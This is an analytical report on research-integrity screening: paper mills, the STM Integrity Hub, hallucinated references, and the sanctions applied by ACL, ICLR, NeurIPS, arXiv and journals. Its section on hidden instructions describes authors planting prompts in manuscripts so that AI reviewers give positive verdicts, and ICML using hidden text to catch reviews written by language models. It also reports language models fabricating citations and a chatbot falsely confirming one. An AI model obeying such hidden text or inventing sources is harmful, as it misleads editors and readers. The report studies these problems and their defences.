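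### The STM Integrity Hub

A single publisher cannot see whether a manuscript is also under review elsewhere. STM, a trade association of scientific publishers, runs a shared screening service, the Integrity Hub, which it launched in 2022. Publishers submit manuscripts to it and choose which checks to run, including outside programs such as those from Clear Skies.

One of the Hub's own programs looks for manuscripts submitted to more than one journal or publisher. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Research Integrity Hub* (2024) reports that the program was checking 20,000 manuscripts a month and finding duplicates in more than 1% of them, or more than 200 a month. An editor can confirm a duplicate relatively easily by comparing the two manuscripts.

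The Hub has expanded quickly, as figures from STM (2025) and STM (2026) show. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | September 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publishers using the Hub | More than 35 | More than 50 |
| Detection tools | 15 | 20 |
| Papers screened per month | 125,000 | 200,000 |
| Suspected mill submissions intercepted per month | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share intercepted | 0.8% | 0.5% |

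The number of interceptions stayed the same while screening grew by 60%. The newer members may receive fewer mill manuscripts, mills may avoid journals that use the Hub, or STM may have carried over the rounded number. By comparison, GIJN reports that Wiley's own detection program flags up to one in seven submissions, though a flag is a much weaker finding than an interception.

STM's published descriptions of the Hub do not report its recall, precision or false positive rate, so it is unclear how many of the 1,000 intercepted manuscripts came from mills and how many mill manuscripts passed the screening.

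### 1,655 records with apparently fictitious authors

Paper mills sell authorship to real customers, but some papers list authors who do not seem to exist. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked language models to invent experts and found that the models kept reusing the same names. When asked for one fictional expert, Claude Sonnet 4, released in 2025, used "Elena Vasquez" in 66% of its answers. When asked for two, it paired that name with "Marcus Chen" in 23%. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured "Aris Thorne".

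Searches for these names led Brzozowski and Chung to two journals that appeared to be fake, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*. They then searched for the journals' names on Zenodo, a public repository run by the physics laboratory CERN, where users can upload papers and receive a DOI. The search returned 1,661 records. Six were real papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 shared three features:

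- Crossref has no journal with the stated title.
- The record claims a publication date between 2020 and 2023, but in 99% of cases the DOI dates from March or April 2026.
- The record has no link to a publisher's version, which authors who upload a published paper normally provide.

The uploads averaged about 25 a day for two months, which suggests that a program made them. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, on 77 records, although the search had not used that name.

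The false dates and nonexistent journals are stronger evidence than the names. In the tests, the models did not favour the name of the second most frequent author, "Liam Chen", and a search for "Elena Vasquez" alone would have found less than 5% of the records. Real people also have these names, and Brzozowski and Chung cannot rule out that a few of the suspect authors exist. The purpose of the records is also unclear, since invented authors do not pay for authorship.

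By May 2026, Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655 records. But their DOIs work, so a reference checker that only resolves identifiers and compares details would accept a reference to any of them.

A list of typical names also goes out of date quickly. "Elena Vasquez" appeared in only 6% of the answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the pair did not appear. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) found that the author names invented by three models had a mix of ethnic origins close to that of real authors, but that the models used a narrower range of names for some groups. The same unusual combination of names on unrelated papers is therefore more informative than any one name.

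### What programs learn from retractions

Most of these programs use retractions as training examples or to test their results. But retractions are imperfect labels because journals retract papers for many reasons. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) counted the reasons in 12,651 records and found that notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases and a paper mill or manipulated peer review in 22%. *Retractions Revisited* (2026) used language models to sort 16,663 retraction notices and attributed only 1,540 to fraud, a category that excluded plagiarism. A training set of all retracted papers would therefore include many that were retracted for honest mistakes.

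Scancar and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using only papers labeled "paper mill". But that label records how Retraction Watch's staff interpreted a journal's notice, and publishers investigate in different ways. Retraction rates differ between publishers by a factor of about 100, Jonas Oppenlaender told Retraction Watch in *Elsevier retracts the least and reinstates the most, new analysis finds*. A classifier learns most about the mills whose customers published in journals that later investigated. Wiley, mainly through Hindawi, was the largest source in the cancer training set.

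The classifier may also score papers partly on their subject. Richardson and colleagues compared neighbouring fields of RNA biology with similar correction rates (1.5% to 2.5%). Retractions peaked at about 4% for papers on long non-coding RNAs but were about 0.1% for those on the gene-editing method CRISPR-Cas9. Long non-coding RNAs were also a common topic among the mill papers in the cancer study. An honest researcher's paper in that field may therefore get a higher score even if nothing in it resembles a template.

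Labels also arrive late, and most of the mill papers in the cancer training set date from 2013 to 2023, so the classifier was trained on little that mills wrote with current language models. This may be one reason why its flags declined after 2022. Scancar and colleagues also suggest that journals may have become better at stopping mills, and that PubMed had not yet listed all the recent papers. Day describes a similar change with AI-written text, which stopped being a good indicator of fraud at the same time as AI became useful for committing it.

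A signal can lose its value within months even if the mills change nothing. Mohasel Arjomandi also ranked papers by how often their journal had retracted others. This ranking was the best screen when it used information available in September 2023, just before a wave of mass retractions, and 6.8% of its top 1,000 papers were later retracted. With information available four months later, the figure was 0.1% because the wave had passed.

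### The risk to honest authors

Screening for tortured phrases poses little risk of wrongly flagging people who write in a second language. A researcher who learned the field in English knows "random forest" as a fixed term and has no reason to replace it. A classifier based on style is riskier because it may flag manuscripts as mill products for writing habits that a group of honest authors shares.

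Scancar and colleagues considered whether their classifier had simply learned to recognise Chinese authors. They were reassured that 90% of the mill papers it missed had first authors in China, compared with 47% of all test papers, but this comparison is misleading because the 47% includes genuine papers, few of which were Chinese. Half of the test papers were mill products, so roughly nine in ten of the mill papers must have been Chinese. The classifier therefore missed Chinese mill papers about as often as one would expect if nationality made no difference.

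The tests could not measure how many honest Chinese papers the classifier flags, because the Chinese papers in the training controls all came from four elite journals, where authors often have experienced colleagues and editors to polish the text. If the classifier flagged 20% of honest papers from ordinary Chinese hospitals and universities, about 76,000 of the 177,907 Chinese papers it flagged would be honest, and its precision for China would be 57%. The real false-positive rate could be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

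The classifier rarely flagged papers from Sweden, Finland and Norway, where authors also write in a second language, so writing in a second language is not enough to cause a flag. But those countries supplied a third of the genuine papers in its training set. The training set had no comparable group from Iran, Egypt or Pakistan, and the classifier flagged 13% to 20% of papers from those countries.

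Honest authors also use templates. A laboratory may test one gene after another with the same method and reuse its own description each time, and inexperienced authors often borrow the structure of a published abstract. Scancar and colleagues suggest checking a larger and more varied set of Chinese papers by hand to improve the labels. Papers whose authors can produce their original laboratory records would be especially useful for measuring how often the classifier flags genuine routine work.

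## What journals, conferences and preprint servers do with a flag

Most conferences and publishers that have described their procedures have a person confirm a flagged reference before they act on it. The consequences vary much more. Authors who submit a fabricated reference may only have to correct it, or they may lose a place at a conference or be barred from posting papers on arXiv for a year.

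### ACL 2026: rejection after acceptance

The computational linguistics conference ACL screened papers twice in 2026. During peer review, reviewers noticed many nonexistent references, and the organisers desk-rejected those submissions, which means that they turned them down without leaving the decision to the reviewers. The second check came after the conference had accepted its papers and the authors had sent in their final versions. ACL's program chairs describe three steps:

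1. An automated system looked for possible citation problems. The chairs felt free to use one because the papers were about to appear in public and no longer had to be anonymous.
2. The program chairs and senior area chairs, who oversee reviewing in each subject area, examined every flagged citation to confirm that the work did not exist.
3. The program chairs rejected the papers with confirmed cases. There were more than 100 of them.

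The chairs held that a nonexistent reference breaks ACL's policy on publication ethics whether a person or a language model wrote it, so they did not try to find out where each one came from. They expressed regret because some authors had probably already made travel plans.

ACL's executive later ruled that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process, so they could not regain a place at the conference just by correcting their bibliographies.

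Checking final versions avoids uploading confidential manuscripts to an outside service and leaves fewer papers to check, because there are fewer accepted papers than submissions. But by then reviewers have already spent time on papers that the conference will reject. The chairs did not publish how many flags the system raised, how many the experts dismissed or how many fabricated references each rejected paper contained. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the system's precision or tell how many papers the conference rejected over a single reference.

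### ICLR and NeurIPS

ICLR 2026 checked papers for hallucinated references during review. In November 2025, its organisers announced that such references violated the conference's Code of Ethics and that they would desk-reject any paper containing them. Reviewers who posted reviews with hallucinated references could also have their own submissions rejected.

ICLR's reference checker searched several bibliographic databases and the web. In a retrospective, the program chairs write that it had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged references to real papers whose titles had been translated into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flags, and the program chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people examined each flagged submission. The program chairs desk-rejected every submission with a confirmed fabricated reference and let authors appeal.

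*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports that GPTZero screened more than 700,000 citations in ICLR submissions and flagged 9,000 for manual checking. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged citations, but the chairs declined to say how many of these they rejected. According to the retrospective, ICLR desk-rejected 779 of its 19,525 submissions for all reasons combined, so at most 779 of the flagged manuscripts were desk-rejected. At least a fifth therefore escaped desk rejection, either because people cleared them or because the authors withdrew them.

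NeurIPS responded more cautiously when GPTZero reported fabricated references in 53 of its 2025 papers. Its board told Goldman (*NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026) that it had instructed reviewers to flag hallucinations that year. It added that understanding the implications of the findings would take much more effort, and that a faulty reference did not necessarily invalidate a paper. The board announced no action against the 53 papers.

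NeurIPS (2026) has since taken a firmer position in its handbook for authors and reviewers, which states that hallucinated citations violate the conference's Code of Conduct and that authors are responsible for every reference, whichever tools they use. The passage does not specify a penalty.

The NeurIPS 2026 track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, used a detector of AI-written text from the company Pangram to screen submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 178 submissions (18.4%) on this evidence and asked for proof that people had contributed substantially to another 123. They had first tested the detector for false positives, but its results are still harder to contest than a flagged reference, because an author can produce a cited work but has no equally simple way to prove who wrote a paragraph. ICLR also ran detectors of AI-written text, but only to select papers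 for area chairs to examine.

### arXiv's one-year ban

ArXiv penalises the authors as well as the paper. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that arXiv would ban authors for one year if their submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a language model generated. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only after a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted them. The announcement bases the penalty on an existing rule that each author takes full responsibility for a paper's contents (excerpted in FlowingData, 2026).

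Dietterich's examples of incontrovertible evidence, quoted by 404 Media, include hallucinated references and comments that a chatbot left in the text, such as an instruction to replace made-up data with the real numbers from an experiment.

arXiv judges whether the authors checked the paper, so it does not have to prove that they meant to deceive. It still has to show that a language model produced the error, which can be difficult if the reference is a corrupted version of a real one. A wholly invented article attributed to a real journal is much stronger evidence that a language model was the source.

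arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints (CERN Courier, 2026). The Next Web reports that a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it before arXiv imposes a ban. Authors can appeal. Dietterich told Nature that arXiv had punished code of conduct violations before but had no standard penalty for misusing generative AI, and that it was publicising the new penalty as a deterrent.

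Dietterich's announcement set no end to the peer-review requirement that follows the ban, but in July arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier that authors could request reinstatement. He said arXiv would ask for peer-reviewed work in "a number of cases" and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. Tay points out that Dietterich announced the policy on X, not on a formal arXiv page, which may be why the details were unclear.

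All co-authors normally share the penalty, including those who did not work on the bibliography. Sigurðsson described two exceptions. ArXiv does not hold people responsible if someone listed them as authors without their consent. If the paper comes from a collaboration of thousands, arXiv leaves the collaboration to identify and sanction the member who posted it, though it may also suspend that person.

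### What journals do with submissions

Journal policies can differ even within one publisher. Alison Johnston co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, which Taylor & Francis publishes. Johnston told Naddaf and Quill that the journal rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Johnston finds them with the plagiarism program iThenticate, which compares a manuscript's references with published bibliographies, and checks suspicious partial matches by hand. The share is high, but it comes from one journal in one month, and with so few submissions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 35%.

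The table shows how this journal and four publishers say they respond to fabricated references in a submission. The information comes from Naddaf and Quill and from Retraction Watch.

| Journal or publisher | Response |
|---|---|
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the manuscript and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws the submission |
| Taylor & Francis | Returns the manuscript to the author, but usually rejects it if the problem affects more than a small proportion of references or the integrity of the whole manuscript |
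| Sage | Rejects it, or asks for a revision if the conclusions are unaffected and nothing suggests wider misconduct |
| Wiley | May ask the author to clarify minor issues |

The publisher Frontiers runs its own AI tool on submissions and finds potential reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts. The tool also looks for irrelevant references and retracted works, so the 5% is not a fabrication rate. Elena Vicario, head of research integrity at Frontiers, told Naddaf and Quill that some flagged references turn out to be fine. IOP Publishing uses Veracity, a program from Grounded AI, to screen submissions to all the journals it owns. PLOS told Retraction Watch in May that it was still exploring options for screening all its journals.

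It is unclear how many fabricated references these checks stop. Joe Shockman, the head of Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that Veracity flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in published work. This suggests that publishers catch a large share, but journals also reject many weak manuscripts for other reasons, and those manuscripts may contain more fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared preprints with their published versions, and their results suggest that journals remove few fabricated references from the papers they publish.

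Naddaf and Quill also used Veracity to look for fabricated references that five large publishers had missed. They ran it on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. At least 65 cited a work that did not seem to exist, 22 had only genuine references, and 13 were unclear. If the rate in the full sample held for all roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year, more than 110,000 would contain such a reference. The true number is probably higher, because the program flagged a few hundred more publications that nobody checked by hand.

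### Corrections and retractions after publication

By February 2026, publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the papers in the *Lancet* audit by Topaz's team, according to *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026). They had acted on the remaining papers, about 45, but many publishers may not yet have known of the problem.

When publishers do respond, the outcomes differ widely. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, published a commentary on the aging brain in September 2025 and retracted it on 6 July 2026. The authors admitted using Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed IDs into formatted references without checking the result. 李 and 梅 report that most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. The NeurIPS board had given a similar formatting error as an example of a fault that might not affect a paper's content. But the *PNAS* authors had also broken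 the journal's rules by including an AI-generated figure, so the references may not have been the only reason for the retraction.

Taylor & Francis retracted an editorial by the editors of the *Journal of Further and Higher Education* on 12 November 2026, six months after the journal published it. Retraction Watch's *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* had reported that at least nine of the editorial's 31 references did not exist or had the wrong journal or authors. According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal’s editors for fake references* (2026), the publisher asked the editors for an explanation, but their answers did not resolve the problem.

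Other journals have corrected papers instead. One article in the *International Dental Journal* cited a garbled version of a preprint by Guillaume Cabanac, one of the researchers who introduced the term "tortured phrases". Cabanac reported the error in January 2026, and by March the journal had replaced the garbled citation with the real reference. A co-author of the article told Naddaf and Quill that the error came from a language model's suggestion and did not affect the conclusions. The Polish journal *Biology of Sport* also chose to correct papers by its own editor-in-chief that cited nonexistent works, as Retraction Watch reported in *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*. The editor denied using AI.

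Corrected reference lists need checking too. In one article in a Springer Nature journal, 12 of the 14 references did not exist. The author sent Retraction Watch two replacement lists, and the first also included references to nonexistent works.

The same publisher may act quickly in one case and slowly in another. Springer Nature retracted a paper on fertility in Hong Kong in December 2025, two months after publication, because a language model had invented some of its references. In November 2025, a Springer Nature journal published an article criticising PubPeer, and PubPeer users soon found that five of the article's references did not appear to exist. One was listed as a *Nature* article by a co-founder of Retraction Watch. The journal had not updated the article a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference*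 (2026).

Critics outside the journals are often the first to identify problems. The British Educational Research Association retracted 19 articles from its main journal in 2026 after complaints from the researcher Stephen Vainker. In *BERA's delusional, self-serving retraction statement*, Vainker objects that the association took nine months to retract a paper with 21 fake references. Vainker also alleges, in Times Higher Education's *Retractions ‘must be the start of AI slop clean-up’, says critic*, that many more faulty papers remain.

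Publishers can also retract papers in bulk. IOP Publishing withdrew nearly 100 papers from three conference proceedings after readers or programs flagged tortured phrases in them, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Cerebral torment’* (2026).

### Whether one fabricated reference should be enough

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading American medical journals, argue that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, they write that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper, and that retractions might lead others to check their references more carefully. Dietterich gives another reason to be strict, which is that if authors did not check the language model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper".

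The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* compares a fabricated reference to an invented experimental result, because authors cite earlier work as evidence for their claims. On this view, the number of fabricated references and the soundness of the rest of the paper don't matter. The post acknowledges that fabricated references can be accidental. A friend of its author asked a language model to reformat a correct bibliography shortly before a deadline, and the model added a nonexistent paper that listed the friend as a co-author. But the post maintains that researchers who use these tools know the risk and should leave time to check.

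David Resnik, a research integrity specialist at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on what the reference contributes to the study's results. Topaz agrees, and would retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but considers a correction more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would require journals to retract all 2,810 papers in the audit, whereas Topaz's might allow corrections for most of the 91% that have only one or two fabricated references.

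A commenter on the blog post replies that authors should not include references that don't matter. *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, by the computer scientist Diomidis Spinellis, quotes a colleague who regards hallucinated references as "very much typos". Spinellis agrees with the commenter that many references are unnecessary, but proposes that journals and conferences require fewer of them. Authors would also embed the official record for each DOI in the manuscript, so that a program could compare it with the reference and people would only have to check the remaining references. Spinellis acknowledges that this would not show whether a cited work supports the claim.

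#### Intent and consistency

PLOS does not automatically classify a fabricated reference as misconduct. Renee Hoch, its head of publication ethics, told Retraction Watch that misconduct involves intent and that the authors' institution has to judge it. Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern University and Resnik propose treating fabricated references as misconduct when they serve as data, as in a literature review, because inventing them then amounts to inventing data.

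Supporters of stricter penalties can answer that a penalty need not depend on intent. ArXiv punishes the failure to check, and ACL requires every cited work to exist. A journal can also retract a paper as unreliable without accusing its authors of dishonesty.

But a rule that covers only fabricated references is inconsistent. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article asks whether journals should also retract papers that cite real works for claims those works do not support. Such miscitations are much more common, and one that supports a paper's main conclusion does more harm than an invented reference in the introduction. Still, there is a practical reason to treat fabrication separately. It is easier to prove, because editors can usually agree that an article does not exist, while experts often disagree about whether a source supports a claim.

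#### Whether it signals other faults

Part of the dispute is about whether papers with one fabricated reference usually have other serious faults. If they do, a strict rule will remove many bad papers, but if they are otherwise like any other paper, it will mostly remove sound ones.

Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that some authors have shown that a tool, such as a translation program, caused the hallucinated references in their paper and that the rest of it was reliable. In Graf's experience, though, such references more often reflect broader problems. The *Journal of Medical Ethics* retracted one such paper in 2026. Its author, an American high-school student, had used AI to find sources and had not checked them, and the journal also found evidence that someone had manipulated the peer review. In *Journal of Medical Ethics retracts article with fake AI-generated references*,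 Leiter (2026) credits an article in another journal with exposing the case.

Such cases are weak evidence about the typical paper, because the worst papers attract the most scrutiny. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the 53 NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or written with heavy AI use, but that does not make their results wrong. A better test would compare how often other errors appear in papers with a fabricated reference and in similar papers without one.

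#### Enforcement at scale

Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, doubts that arXiv can enforce its ban widely. He points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) that staff would have to judge each case and then respond to appeals. Zhao and colleagues estimated that arXiv gained 3,353 fabricated references in August 2025 alone. Even if each affected paper contained three, that would be more than 1,100 papers.

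ICLR checked about 1,000 flagged manuscripts, but it runs once a year and has many volunteers. ArXiv received 42,000 new papers in October 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), so about every two weeks it takes in as many papers as ICLR 2026 did in total. The same month, arXiv began limiting each author to two submissions per month, which 澎湃新闻 (2026) describes as a response to the surge in submissions. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were already struggling to keep up.

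ArXiv could save work by punishing only some offenders, but Richardson warns that its one-year ban would then deter few people. If arXiv caught 2% of offenders, the average penalty per offender would be about a week (0.02 × 365 days = 7.3 days). Authors may still fear a ban more than this average suggests, because it would also damage their reputation and affect their co-authors.

Anna Abalkina, a research integrity specialist at the Free University of Berlin, supports the ban despite these difficulties. Abalkina told Times Higher Education that science has many rules but few ways of enforcing them, that the ban mainly targets paper mills, and that honest authors can appeal.

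Returning flagged references to the author before review would take much less work than deciding on bans. Topaz's team recommends that publishers check references automatically before review. An author with a genuine but obscure source could then supply a copy, and nobody would have to decide who was at fault. However, careless authors could correct the bibliography and leave other errors in place, which is a drawback for those who see a fabricated reference as a warning about the whole paper.

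## How fabricated content evades the checks

Many fabricated references go unnoticed without any attempt to hide them, because a paper contains only one or two or because a search seems to confirm them. Some authors also try to mislead the people and programs that assess their work, but the evidence on this is patchier. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 230 publications and institutional records on AI in research and peer review. It found good evidence that authors manipulate AI reviewers and that conferences respond, but much less on how authors adapt to new controls.

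### One or two among many

Fabricated references usually appear among genuine ones. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of arXiv papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points.

Examining only papers with several flags saves time but can miss most of the papers with fabricated references. Sakai and colleagues recommend a closer look when a paper has three or four flags. In their audit, a threshold of three would have cut the number of papers to examine from 2,950 to 168, but those 168 included only 96 of the 295 papers with a fabricated reference.

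Some fabricated references also cannot be confirmed as fake. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* counted a reference only if the journal or proceedings it named could be searched. It left out references to websites and blogs because a missing page may once have existed.

### How an invented paper gets into Google Scholar

In December 2025, the education researcher Ben Williamson, who edits a journal, received a manuscript that cited a 2021 article by Williamson called "Education governance and datafication". Williamson had never written it. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that a web search turned up the same title with a second author, a different journal and a different year. That version did not exist either, but it had 43 citations in Google Scholar.

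Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* explains how a fabricated reference can gain a Google Scholar entry. Google Scholar extracts the references from each paper it indexes and tries to match them to documents. If it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference itself, with a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. This helps catalogue the many real works that exist only in print or outside the index, but it also lets other authors find and cite an invented paper, which raises its citation count.

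Sakai and colleagues found another example, a paper on "distraction-based attack prompts" that supposedly appeared at ACL 2024. The conference published no such paper, yet Google Scholar lists it and other papers cite it.

Authors were citing invented papers long before chatbots. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes a made-up article that had been cited almost 400 times. Some papers that cite the nonexistent article attributed to Williamson are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, though Tay warns that these are poor sources whose dates may be wrong.

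A high citation count does not mean that many people have independently seen the work, because people may have copied the reference from each other or language models may have invented it more than once. A later study of the Williamson reference, summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, found that references invented by language models are predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords.

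#### How fast these entries are growing

Zhao and colleagues counted references that they could not link to any publication but that Google Scholar showed in other papers' reference lists. The rate of these citation-only entries has risen steeply since 2024 in all four archives they studied. They published the results as charts without exact figures, but the scale for PubMed Central runs from 0.6% to 1.1% of references, so such entries were fairly common even before the rise. Many of the older ones are probably real but obscure works, so the growth is more informative than the level.

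In *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain that their audit accepted a citation-only Google Scholar record as proof that a work existed only if the record had at least three citations. They set this minimum because Google Scholar might otherwise have taken the record from the paper they were checking. The rule would still accept the Williamson reference, which has 43 citations.

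A checker that treats any Google Scholar entry as proof that a reference is real will therefore miss a growing number of fabricated references. It will also raise fewer flags, which could look like an improvement in the literature. People can also mistake an entry for proof. Hallucinator, for example, gives users a Google Scholar link for each suspect reference, and a hurried user might clear the flag after seeing an entry there.

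Web searches have the same weakness. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find Williamson's article. It answered that the article existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. A paid version sometimes recognised the reference as fake after finding a social media post that exposed it, but the answer changed with the wording of the question. This matters for checkers such as RefChecker, which send their hardest cases to a language model with web search.

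OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar seem safer because, according to Tay, they appear to show only references they can match to a work in their databases. But loose matching can attach an invented reference to a real paper. Google Scholar did this when it credited Guillaume Cabanac with the garbled reference in the *International Dental Journal*. That error helped expose the reference, since Naddaf and Quill report that Cabanac discovered it through an automatic citation alert.

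### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

The clearest evidence of deliberate manipulation is text that authors hide in a manuscript for a language model to read. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 arXiv manuscripts with such text. Ten contained a request for a positive review, three a request to recommend acceptance, two both requests, and three a detailed outline.

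The list proves that authors tried this, but not that any of them got a better review as a result. Wang and colleagues do cite controlled experiments in which researchers changed AI reviewers' verdicts without improving the science. The 18 cases also don't show how common the practice is, because they include only publicly posted manuscripts that someone searched.

Hidden text is a risk for any check in which a language model reads the manuscript, including checks for unsupported claims and mistaken calculations. It should have little effect on a program that only compares titles and authors with an index. One defence is to extract the text from an image of the page, so that the model receives only what a human reader can see.

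ICML classed hidden instructions as abuse of peer review in its 2026 rules, alongside collusion. The penalty is "cascading desk rejections", which can extend beyond the offending paper.

ICML also used hidden text to catch reviewers who broke its rules on language models. Reviewers had agreed either to avoid language models entirely or to use them within limits. The organisers placed hidden instructions in every submitted paper to detect reviews written by a language model. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), 398 reviewers who had also submitted papers broke the rules. ICML rejected the 497 submissions associated with them, about 2% of the total.

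Researchers disagree about using hidden prompts to catch AI-written peer reviews. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences’ use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), Atito calls the tactic a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers for wider problems with peer review. Shah, who led the effort at ICML, considers it feasible and reports overwhelming support from researchers. The tactic does at least catch conduct that is hard to prove in other ways.

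### Whether paper mills drop known signs

Paper mills have reason to avoid leaving a sign once editors know about it. Tortured phrases, such as "irregular timberlands" for "random forest", arose when mills reworded text to evade plagiarism checks. Current language models can reword a passage without producing such phrases, so the phrases may become less common even if mills are unaware of the Problematic Paper Screener.

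It is difficult to show that paper mills have adapted to detection. The cancer classifier's flags declined after 2022, for example, but a change in the mills' templates is only one possible explanation. To tell whether mills have adapted, researchers would need to identify mill papers through other evidence, such as sales records, and compare how often a sign occurred in them before and after it became public.

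ICLR reported that some authors may have submitted several slightly different versions of the same paper to its 2026 conference, perhaps reworded by a language model, without mentioning the others. Rewording makes duplicates harder for a text-comparison program to find, but these authors may only have wanted more chances of acceptance. ICML now requires authors to cite and discuss their own related submissions and to give reviewers copies. If they do not, ICML may reject all their submissions.

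An existence check also cannot detect citations that were sold, because the cited papers are real. Richardson (2025) describes one citation-selling operation and concludes, from the authors who kept reappearing in the reference lists, that it served dozens of clients and perhaps hundreds.

### When authors run the checker first

Sakai and colleagues want authors to check their bibliographies before submission, when errors are easy to fix. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026), an experiment with the language model Claude Opus 5, describes such a check. RefChecker found no errors in the paper's first 26 references and issued 19 warnings. A manual review traced all 19 to harmless differences, such as a preprint that had since appeared at a conference. The paper adds that the check does not establish that every source supports the claims near its citation.

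The distinction matters more as more authors run these programs. A fabricated reference is useful to an editor partly because it suggests that the author may not have read the sources. If a check before submission removes the reference, the editor loses that sign, but the author may still not have read the sources. In the table's invented example, 100 of 1,000 manuscripts are by authors who did not read their sources, and the check removes the fabricated references from nine in ten of the manuscripts that contain them.

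| | No check before submission | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts with a fabricated reference | 40 | 4 |
| Of these, manuscripts with unread sources | 30 | 3 |
| Manuscripts with a clean bibliography | 960 | 996 |
| Of these, manuscripts with unread sources | 70 (7.3%) | 97 (9.7%) |

An editor could once identify 30 of the 100 careless authors by their fabricated references, but can now identify only three. A clean bibliography was already weak evidence of careful reading. It is now almost worthless, because 9.7% of manuscripts with clean bibliographies have careless authors, barely below the 10% among all manuscripts.

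The result also depends on how authors respond to a flag. Some will look for the right source and read it. Others may delete the reference and keep the claim, or replace the reference with a real paper that has a similar title. Such a replacement can turn a fabricated reference into a miscitation, which is harder to detect.

Some evidence suggests that the genuine references in papers with fabricated ones also deserve suspicion. Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated references tend to credit prominent researchers, and that the genuine references in the same papers do so more than those in similar papers without fabricated references. This is probably because a language model suggested many of the genuine ones too. It is unknown whether the authors read them, but unread references are an old problem. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it.

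Tay describes a design for search tools in which the language model never writes a reference. Each retrieved passage has a code. The model cites a passage by inserting its code, and an ordinary program confirms that the code exists and replaces it with the stored record. This almost eliminates fabricated references, but the model can still misstate what the passage says.

The audits by Topaz's team, Zhao and colleagues, and Sakai and colleagues did not measure what happens to unsupported claims when authors check references first. A journal could test this by offering a checker to a random half of its authors, then having experts compare a sample of claims from both groups with the sources they cite. If fabricated references became rarer but miscitations did not, the checker would have improved the bibliographies without making the claims better supported.

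Checking first is still worthwhile because it saves readers from searching for papers that do not exist and keeps invented works out of the indexes.

### Defences and their limits

Comparing authors catches many references that a title search would accept, but it depends on the index record being accurate. Sakai and colleagues found that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar both listed a real OpenAI paper on safe exploration without its first author, Alex Ray. A program that required an exact author match would flag a correct reference to that paper and accept one that left out Ray. If Google Scholar built its record from a fabricated reference, the invented authors will match.

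Searching several indexes helps if they obtained their records separately. A Google Scholar entry, a library catalogue page and a chatbot's answer may all come from one faulty bibliography. The publisher's table of contents is better evidence than any number of such copies. A checker could therefore ignore entries that exist only as citations, but it would then fail to confirm some real books and reports, so it should label references it cannot confirm "unverified" instead of "fabricated".

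Undisclosed signals are harder for authors to prepare for. ArXiv automatically screens submissions for features such as unusual bibliography patterns, according to Zhao and colleagues' supplement, and passes suspect ones to moderators. However, outsiders cannot measure the false positive rate of an undisclosed test, and an accused author cannot contest it. ICLR avoided much of this problem with its AI-text detectors by acting on a flagged paper only if a person then found concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. Secret signals also tend to work only once. For example, reviewers who have read about ICML's hidden instructions can now look for them.

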